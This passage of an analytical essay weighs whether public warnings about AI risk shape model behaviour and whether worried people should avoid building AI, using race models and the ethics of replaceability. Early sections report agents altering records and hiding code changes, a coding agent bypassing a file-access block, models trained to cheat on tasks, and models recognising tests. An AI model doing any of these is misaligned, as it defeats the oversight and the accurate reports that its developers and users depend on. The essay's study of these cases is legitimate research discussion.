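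Good post-training, then, can do a great deal to correct what a model learns in pretraining. A month later, OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that training models to behave beneficially in realistic scenarios also improved their behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. Neither company has solved the problem, though. In later simulations, Anthropic still found agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

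### The case against worrying

The best-known reply to Turner's hypothesis is the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025). It responded to some readers of the group's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI may escape human control, who had objected that future models would learn dangerous behavior from it.

Its main argument is that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude does not usually behave like the Terminator, and it even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most text on the internet does not show. The group also expected companies to use a growing share of their computing power for trial-and-error training, which rewards success at difficult tasks. A model might learn from this to treat rules as obstacles, whatever it had read. The group's example was a coding agent at the company Replit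 that had been told not to edit a certain file. When users blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block.

The group also discussed the clearest experiment then available, in which Anthropic trained models on fake documents about Claude. In some documents, Claude often cheated on its tasks to earn a higher score, and in others it never did. The model trained on the first kind cheated more, but fairly simple post-training mostly removed this tendency.

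Kutasov's findings show a weakness in this argument. Post-training can override what a model has read only in the situations it prepares the model for. A reader had already suggested, in a comment on the group's article, that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on characters from pretraining. An AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably face many situations its developers had not foreseen.

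The argument about trial-and-error training is stronger, and it weakens the case for silence. If practice on difficult tasks can teach a model to get around its overseers, removing every story about rogue AI would not prevent that. Even without those stories, an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a practical reason to avoid being switched off.

AI Futures Project added that any one piece of writing is a "drop in the ocean", and Tice's experiment supports this. The model was trained on about 7.4 million negative stories, and its misaligned rate before post-training rose by six percentage points. If every story contributed equally, each one added less than a millionth of a percentage point. A widely copied essay would have a larger effect, and so would a document about a specific model, which its successors might treat as a description of themselves. But an ordinary author could reasonably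 stop worrying about corrupting AI.

### Silence or better training data?

All the world's writing about AI might still have a noticeable effect, even if no single article does. This gives the argument that people should stop warning about AI a new version of its second premise, that warnings make AI systems behave worse. The argument still needs its third premise, that warnings do more harm than good. Silence also has to be a better remedy than changing how developers use the text.

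Developers can filter stories about rogue AI out of the training data, label them so that the model learns to treat them as bad examples, or add good examples. A company can do any of these by itself. Avoiding the subject would work only if novelists, journalists and researchers everywhere cooperated, and they could not take back what they had already published.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, asked Turner to make clear that he was not recommending silence. Turner added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", in which he wrote that people who were pessimistic about AI should keep sharing their opinions. He also doubted that self-censorship could make much difference among trillions of other tokens.

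Martin Randall, another commenter on Turner's post, argued that it is hard to imagine how the warnings could have been a mistake. If training on unfiltered human text is safe, the warnings did no harm. If it is dangerous, somebody has to tell people. The warnings were a mistake only if human text would have been safe without them, and Randall argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already made it unsafe in 1968.

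The last step does not follow, because a small amount of bad text may do less harm than a large amount. But Tice's results give another reason to doubt that human text would have been safe without writing about dangerous AI. The model trained on almost no text about AI still chose the misaligned option on 31% of the main questions, although a model that small must have misunderstood some of them.

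The most effective remedy in Tice's experiment also depended on warnings. The researchers took their main scenarios from writing about AI risk, including *AI 2027*, and generated stories in which the AI behaved well in each one. A story about an AI that considers deceiving its developers and decides against it would have been harder to write if nobody had described how an AI might do so. Young describes a later experiment that also used descriptions of bad behaviour. A model with 120 billion parameters read documents about AI that was misaligned only in a special "quarantine" mode, and the researchers found that they could use such documents to control where the misalignment appeared.

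Keeping quiet about the methods researchers use to catch misbehaving models is easier to justify. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, found that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4 recognised in less than 10% of cases that it was being tested, while its successor mentioned being tested in over 80%. According to Transformer, this was probably because the newer model had seen such tests during training. Alek Westover of Redwood argues that a model that has not read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and might make a mistake that gives it away.

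Developers can filter this material out of the training text, but an agent with internet access could still look it up. So researchers may have reason to keep some details of their monitoring private, just as Szilard withheld his reactor paper.

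## Would dangerous AI be built if everyone who fears it stayed away?

Szilard withheld his reactor paper but kept working on reactors. Under the stay-away conclusion, people who fear dangerous AI would go further and give up the work itself. That conclusion holds only if others would not do the work in their place. Whether they would depends on how many developers have an independent incentive, meaning a reason to build that would remain if nobody warned of the danger and the worried stayed away. Such reasons can include profit, military advantage and prestige.

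### Builders who bear only part of the harm

In the earlier worked example, building a system brought a gain of 5 and a 10% chance of a loss of 100. The builder bore the whole loss, so people who understood the danger held back because their expected loss of 10 was larger than the gain.

Now suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the loss and other people bear the rest. The developer expects to lose 2 and gain 5, so it builds, even though everyone else expects to lose 8.

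This developer understands the danger. In the original example, people stopped building once they put the conditional risk above 5%. A developer that bears a fifth of the loss would lose only 20 in a catastrophe, so it will build unless it puts the risk above 25%. It can believe a warning that the risk is 10% and still have a selfish reason to go ahead.

Even a risk of extinction might not deter developers. They would die too, but they would be a tiny fraction of the dead, and a selfish developer might accept a small chance of dying in return for wealth or fame. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races between great powers, treats this combination of private benefits and widely shared risks as a common feature of new technologies.

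A developer might also go ahead without any competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model firms that earn more as they push a technology further but also run a greater risk of a disaster that would end all the firms' profits. A firm with no rival keeps going as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, it would do another month's work that raised profits by 5% and carried a 2% risk of disaster. In the model, competing firms push the technology at least as far as a firm with no rival would. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they can go well past where the public would want them to stop.

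### Ten developers, four of them worried

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each decides independently, with a 30% chance of building it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If four of them fear the AI and stay away, the chance is still 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. Eight of the ten would have to stay away to bring it down to about half.

The four who stay away do cause some delay. If the 30% is each developer's chance of building the system within ten years, and the developers keep trying at the same rate, the chance that at least one of the ten has built it reaches 97% after ten years. With only the remaining six, it reaches 97% after about 17 years. Those seven extra years could be very valuable if people used them to make AI safer.

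However, the developers may not decide independently. In the extreme case, the system has a 30% chance of turning out to be practical, and if it does, every developer builds it. The chance that at least one developer builds it is then 30% whether there are ten developers or six, so the four do not lower it by leaving.

The risk also depends on which developers remain. Suppose the first developer to build the system decides the outcome, all participating developers are equally likely to be first, and the four worried ones are more careful than the rest. The table gives the overall risk of catastrophe for two sets of invented figures.

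| Conditional risk, worried developers | Conditional risk, the others | Overall risk if all ten take part | Overall risk if the worried four leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 21% | about 26% |
| 20% | 22% | 20.6% | 19.4% |

In the top row, the average conditional risk across the ten developers is 22%. Multiplying this by the 97% chance that somebody builds the system gives an overall risk of about 21%. When the four worried developers leave, somebody is less likely to build the system, but whoever builds it will be one of the six less careful developers, and that extra danger outweighs the reduced chance of building. In the bottom row, the worried developers are barely safer than the others, so they do more good by leaving.

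With these numbers of developers, the worried ones reduce the risk by staying only if their own conditional risk is below about 77% of the others'. If the others' conditional risk is 30%, theirs has to be below about 23%. Being afraid does not guarantee that their risk is that low. Worried people founded Anthropic, but Coxon left it believing that it was not acting responsibly.

The calculation also assumes that leaving does not change how the other six behave, and that a careful first builder protects everyone from careless later ones, perhaps by using its system to defend against theirs. If it can't, every system adds its own danger. With the figures in the top row, the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 50% if all ten took part and 43% if the four left. In that case, the four would reduce the risk by leaving unless their own systems were perfectly safe.

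The case for staying depends heavily on the claim that a careful developer would avert the danger by building the AI first. People who join a frontier developer to make it safer rarely state this claim, though some hope to improve safety in ways that do not depend on being first, such as developing methods that other companies can use.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The last example gave worried developers the same 30% chance of building as everyone else, which may exaggerate what they achieve by leaving. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which the worried would have no influence. Each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, but wants to take it only if it would do good on balance. They all make honest mistakes in judging this, some too hopeful and some too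 gloomy. If each acts on their own judgement, the most hopeful member decides for the whole group.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Their restraint made no difference once Austin acted, and rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

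Suppose the true value of building a system is −1, so nobody should build it. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer builds the system if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers makes such an error is therefore about 1 − 0.84^N, which is 50% for four developers and 82% for ten. With ten developers, somebody will probably build the system even though the estimates are correct on average.

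If the four developers with the gloomiest estimates leave, the chance that the system gets built remains 82%, because the most hopeful developer is still there. In this model, people who fear the system enough to stay away would not have built it anyway.

Developers can correct for the curse even if they never speak to one another. The highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders bid less than their estimate. A developer can likewise ask what the system would be worth if everybody else had judged it not worth building. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which projects are as likely to be good as bad. If there are two developers, each should act only if their estimate of a project's value is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. But a worried developer can't make this correction for an optimistic one.

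The assumption of independent errors probably makes the curse look worse than it is for AI. Developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to share many of their mistakes, and ten developers may make only a few independent judgements. The assumption that everyone is trying to do good makes the curse look milder than it is, because a developer that wants money or power may build a system even after judging it harmful on balance.

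Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the curse to AI and point out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, includes a version in which the problem is a developer who always ignores safety. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them does this, and that developer then wins the race. It would still be in the race if the careful developers left.

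### Does a smaller race make the others safer?

So far each developer's level of care has been treated as fixed. But developers in a race may cut back on safety to win, and with fewer rivals, those who remain might become more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a simple race of this kind.

Each of n teams has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

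A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then receives e more than if a rival had won. The benefit of the reduction is therefore ε × se/μ.

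The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε × 1/n. No team gains by changing its choice when the benefit equals the cost, and this happens when

s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is greater than en, the teams take every precaution and the chance is zero. Adding teams raises the chance because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by taking a risk.

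Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for races in which each team knows only its own capability and for races in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table applies all three formulas to a case where μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Number of teams | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if all teams know everything |
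|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

In the model, if four of ten teams leave, the chance of disaster falls by between 10 and 13 percentage points because the remaining teams become more careful. This supports the case for staying away, but the model treats all the teams alike, so those that leave are no more afraid of disaster than those that stay. If the teams that left were more careful than the rest, their absence could cancel some or all of the benefit.

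Extra teams don't always add to the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster with μ at 10 and e at 1 is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

The table also shows that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more. When every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is only narrowly ahead therefore has to sacrifice safety to stay there.

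The chance of disaster therefore depends on which team leaves. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.4, everyone knows this, and e is 1. The leader is 0.5 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader leaves because it is worried, the other two are only 0.1 apart and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the second team leaves instead, the leader is 0.6 ahead and the chance falls to 40%.

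Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar idea in 2024 to argue that the United States should race China. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and put more effort into safety. A longer lead does have this effect in the model, but there the leader wants to avoid disaster and uses its lead to do so. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration, by contrast, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would behave as intended.

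The result about information is less secure than the result about leads. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so a team that is behind can still win. Teams that learn they are evenly matched still cut corners, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The second effect is usually larger, so it is safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

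Real people may not calculate as these teams do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with a game in which people chose between safe development and faster but risky development. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known finish. Players who fell behind took more risks. If developers behave like these players, a worried leader might make its rivals more careful by leaving, since they would no longer be so far behind. The opposite happened when the leader of the three teams left. A game played for small stakes can't show which effect would be larger among companies.

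### Who would still want to build it?

Pinker knew of no projects to build AGI in 2018. A survey two years later found 72 such projects in 37 countries, according to Rendall and colleagues, and some of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety. Many of these projects may have been too small to succeed, but the survey came before ChatGPT had shown how much the public wanted such systems.

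By 2026 the frontier developers also had paying customers. Anthropic's founders feared dangerous AI, but its customers pay for help with their work. If Anthropic closed, many of these customers would presumably buy from OpenAI or Google instead, giving those companies more money and more reason to build.

The ten-developer example did not include this. If each remaining developer's chance of building the system rose from 30% to 40% because the four worried developers left, the chance that at least one built it would be 95% instead of 88%.

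Some of the people with the most to spend or gain have never shared the fear. Nadella and Huang both played down the danger, and their companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, would have no reason to leave the industry just because worried people did. Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "hysterical" in 2016, and in August 2026 he wrote about the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". AI chip makers have an especially strong incentive to stay, because they can sell to whichever developers remain.

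The chip trade with China shows how strong these interests are. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026 Washington announced it would tighten them again, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were looking for ways to get more out of the computing power they had.

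Governments have their own motives for building AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. These statements are better evidence of interest than of spending. China's interest is partly industrial. Reuters found that its government was encouraging methods that make AI cheaper to run and easier to use in factories.

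People who don't fear a rogue AI would still want to build AI for higher sales, more productive factories or a stronger army. These incentives would remain if every worried researcher resigned, and they are the main reason to doubt that staying away would prevent dangerous AI.

### Developers who depend on one another

The developers' incentives are not fully independent, though, because investments connect some of them. Google owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic while developing its own models, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. If one developer withdrew because it thought the technology was too dangerous, its investors might lose confidence in the other developers, or they might move their money to them. The withdrawal would probably affect the other developers, but we can't tell from these connections whether it would help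 or hurt them.

Some companies also race mainly because others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh begin their paper with this exchange because it illustrates a case in their model where the risk is high enough that each firm would stop if and only if its rival did.

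A company that would stop if its rivals did has a much weaker incentive to build dangerous AI than one that would build it regardless. If most frontier developers were willing to stop on that condition, the withdrawal of a few could lead the rest to stop. But Hassabis and Amodei are among the leaders who take the danger seriously, so we can infer little from their answers about Zuckerberg or Huang. Even they would need to be confident that the others had stopped, which depends on agreements and how they are enforced.

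Fear of a foreign rival can also be mistaken. Einstein later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to develop an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Rendall and colleagues think Americans may be making a similar mistake about China, which does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studied the idea of such a race and concluded that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation.

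If they are right, better information about China would weaken one American reason to build. But they specify that China is not obviously racing *in public*, and a secret project would not show up in speeches and policy papers. China might also start racing in response to American talk about a race, much as Truman's announcement hastened the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Correcting American beliefs about China would also not reduce the profits from building AI.

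### Followers who copy the leaders

Many developers also depend on the leaders' work. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a powerful "teacher" model and uses them to train a smaller "student". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and company disclosures, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

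In a 2024 project, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for developers short of computing power.

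Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can't transfer all of the original's abilities, and the developer still needs advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, an American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor among several, including better engineering, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, since the US government was trying to restrict distillation and the Chinese companies had been accused of wrongdoing.

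American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each major open-weight model was behind the best proprietary ones by finding the first publicly available proprietary model that had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier gaps were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different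 index, found an average gap of four months since the start of 2026.

These figures may understate how far behind the followers are, since developers can tune a model to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not obtain. Raschka points out that the leaders may also have had better models they had not released.

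The gap between leaders and followers has been measured only when the followers had somebody to follow, so it doesn't show how soon they would have built equally capable systems if the leaders had stayed away. We would also expect a short gap if the followers were copying, and in that case they might have been much slower without the leaders.

Suppose the four worried developers in the earlier example are the leaders, and without them each of the other six has only a 15% chance of building the system. The chance that at least one of the six builds it falls to 62%, compared with 88% if they need no help. Staying away would then reduce the chance of dangerous AI much more than the simple calculation suggested, though it would still be more likely than not to be built.

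Some evidence supports this possibility. In Raschka's comparison, the top proprietary model on 3 December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The first models to reach the scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo were also Anthropic's. On this index, a company founded by people who fear dangerous AI has led other developers.

However, the comparison includes only the first developer to reach each score, so a rival that got there a week later would not appear in it. If Anthropic had never existed, the followers could have copied OpenAI or Google instead. How much they would have lost depends on Anthropic's lead over the next-best developer, which can't be inferred from its lead over the followers.

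## If someone else would build it anyway, does one's own choice matter?

How much the followers would have lost without Anthropic is a question about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened if they had not. People face the same question when they choose a job. A researcher who turns down a post at a frontier developer may think she has helped prevent a dangerous AI, while one who accepts may think somebody else would have taken the post anyway. Both are estimating how much would change if they stayed away, but they make opposite assumptions about what other people would do.

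| | "If nobody works on it, it will not be built" | "Someone else would do it anyway" |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | If I stay away, others will too | If I stay away, others will do my share |
| Estimated effect of staying away | Nearly everything | Nearly nothing |
| Practical advice | Refuse the work | Take the work, and perhaps do it more carefully than the next person would |
| Typical error | Treating one person's choice as everybody's | Assuming that replacements are immediate, complete and just as careful |

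Either premise can be true. If only one person in the world knows how to do a necessary piece of work, her refusal stops it. If a hundred equally good candidates want a post, the employer will hardly notice if one withdraws. Most research jobs are somewhere in between.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observes that people worried about AI tended to treat any force above zero as unlimited, which led them to overlook intermediate cases. If they couldn't delay AI forever, they considered the delay worthless, and if a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they dismissed it altogether. Grace called this diagnosis "very possibly" unfair, but it fits both columns of the table.

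The belief that someone else will do the work can be self-fulfilling, like Chadwick's belief that some country was bound to build the atomic bomb. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at the frontier companies, where people had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman applied the same reasoning to a whole company, proposing to build AI because nobody could stop its development.

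### How soon, who and how safe

A person's work can affect how soon a dangerous AI arrives, who builds it and how safe it is. Coxon's work on pretraining mainly affected the timing. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, at Anthropic. His work is mainly on safety, although safety research can also speed up AI, as training on human feedback did.

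If someone resigns and is replaced by a person who is just as skilled but less careful, the system would be built just as soon and would be more dangerous. A careful but slower replacement would delay the system without making it more dangerous. The argument that "someone else would do it" is therefore incomplete until we know what that person would do differently.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a resignation that delays AI by a day does more good in 2026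 than it would have in 2023. He is talking mainly about technical research, though. Legislators could also have used the extra time in 2023, since it takes years to pass laws and set up regulators.

### Ten thousand researchers

Suppose 10,000 researchers produce five years of progress towards a dangerous AI, and each contributes an equal share. Five years is about 1,825 days, so each researcher accounts for about 4.4 hours of progress. If one of them leaves and replacements make up four fifths of her work, the loss is about 53 minutes.

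The four fifths could result from changes in pay. When a researcher leaves, employers compete for the people who remain, and salaries rise slightly. Higher salaries attract some new researchers and lead employers to leave some posts unfilled. If four people join for every post left unfilled, newcomers offset four fifths of the loss.

Adding up the smaller figure, 0.04 days, for all 10,000 researchers gives about one year. But if all 10,000 left and nobody replaced them, the full five years of progress would be lost. The smaller figure is correct only for somebody who leaves while nearly everyone else stays and spare candidates are available, so it can't be used to work out what would happen if everyone left.

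For example, suppose the spare candidates can do the work of at most 800 researchers. If 1,000 researchers leave, the candidates replace four fifths of their work, and the loss is about a tenth of a year. If all 10,000 leave, the candidates replace only 8% of their work, and the loss is 4.6 years. Each departure adds 0.04 days to the loss until the candidates run out, and 0.18 days after that.

Estimates of individual impact can also add up to more than the total impact. If a project needs two specialists and nobody can replace either of them, each can truthfully say that the project would fail without her. Adding their estimates counts the same failure twice.

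Real researchers don't contribute equal shares. Someone who contributes a hundred times the average would account for 18 days, and would probably be harder to replace. Progress can also come in jumps. A resignation might have a 99% chance of delaying nothing and a 1% chance of delaying an important training run by 18 days. The average delay is still 0.18 days, even though the person who leaves will probably see no effect.

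A delay of even 0.04 days can matter when it affects everybody. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people as soon as it arrives. Delaying it by 0.04 days gives them an expected total of about 80,000 extra years of life. But in the other 90% of cases, the delay postpones whatever good the system would do, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether delay is good overall.

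### Bandits, miners and bankers

Philosophers discussed this problem long before it came up in AI. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that somebody equally competent would otherwise take the job. Glover pointed out that a hired assassin could say the same. Most of us would reject the assassin's excuse, but Glover thought that people who judge choices by their outcomes would find it hard to explain why.

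He distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

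Glover answered that if it takes 100 acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. By the same reasoning, a researcher can't dismiss 0.18 days of progress just because nobody would notice it.

But dividing the harm doesn't answer the weapons scientist, who claims that the harm would be just as large without him. For cases like his, Glover looked for side effects. Taking the job might make it seem respectable, for example, and refusing it might encourage others to refuse. If there are no such effects, someone who cares only about outcomes has to accept the excuse, and many people will see this as a reason to care about more than outcomes. Glover considered one alternative, from the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, but "not through me". A researcher could take the same view of dangerous AI, but this can mean putting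 her own innocence ahead of the people she might have protected by staying.

Derek Parfit took up these questions in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to measure what a person achieves by her share of a joint result. Parfit imagined 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. A fifth person will take your place on the platform if you go, so 110 people will survive instead of 100. Counting by shares wrongly favors helping with the lift, because your share of the 100 lives saved would be 25, more than the ten you could save alone.

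This example supports reasoning about replaceability, which can favor leaving a frontier developer as well as joining one. A safety researcher whom the developer could easily replace may do more good somewhere that can't find enough people.

Parfit still did not think that being replaceable excuses people from blame. In another example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that he would have died anyway. Parfit answered that they killed him together. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

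For AI, the smallest group may be hard to identify. Suppose a project has 10,000 researchers and needs at least 6,000 to succeed. Any 4,001 of them could stop it by leaving, so there is an enormous number of smallest groups, and no researcher can tell whether hers is the one that matters. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a more basic objection in "Group Morality" (1987), arguing that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the right thing, given what the others are doing. If everyone on a crowded motorway is driving too fast, it doesn't follow that any one driver should suddenly slow down, because that may cause a crash. A safety researcher at a frontier developer might similarly argue that even if the developer is acting wrongly, it doesn't follow that she should quit.

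William MacAskill applied replaceability to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that many people who want to do good could do more by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary than by working for a charity. If a good applicant turns down a charity job, somebody nearly as good will probably take it, so by taking it she would add only the difference between them. If she becomes a banker and donates, she achieves more, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have kept the money. MacAskill thought this could hold even if the bank does some harm, since it would do much the same harm without her.

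But replacement is rarely complete. In the example above, a fifth of each researcher's contribution disappears when she leaves. A fifth of the harm a banker does may be small compared with her donations, but a fifth of a researcher's contribution to a possible catastrophe may still be large. MacAskill later became more cautious. In an article for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, he and Benjamin Todd advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases.

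An older objection is about integrity. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only outcomes matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams argued that this answer is wrong once we consider George's integrity, because he would have to spend his working life acting against his deepest commitments.

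Benton describes seeing George's problem on Anthropic's safety team. Many safety researchers he knows feel that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic uses a version of the replaceability argument to explain why it exists. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company acknowledges that it is in a "peculiar position" because it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it anyway. It calls this a calculated bet and reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

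Anthropic's bet can fail even if powerful AI is coming regardless, because the company might bring it sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts a "real tension" here. He argues that Anthropic has lowered the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it, but writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei wants Anthropic to make other companies safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this plan does not depend on building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy Anthropic's published safety techniques, for example, and they also compete with it for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the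 practice.

Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that without Anthropic there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI within a certain period, and a 30% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 24%. Suppose Anthropic raises the chance that somebody builds it to 90% but, by setting a good example, lowers the chance of catastrophe if it is built to 25%. The overall risk falls to 22.5%, so Anthropic has made the world safer. If the good example lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 28%, the overall risk rises to about 25%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic.

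Amodei's evidence about recruitment is relevant to the conditional risk, but it is his own account and does not measure how much safer the other companies became. A company might also copy the practices that attract candidates but not others that matter more. Still, there is no reason to think the effect is zero, since companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

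Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, including the arrival of powerful AI, because technologies develop where there is money and regulation changes where the money is. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Karpf's argument is a reason to want someone with less at stake to make that judgement.

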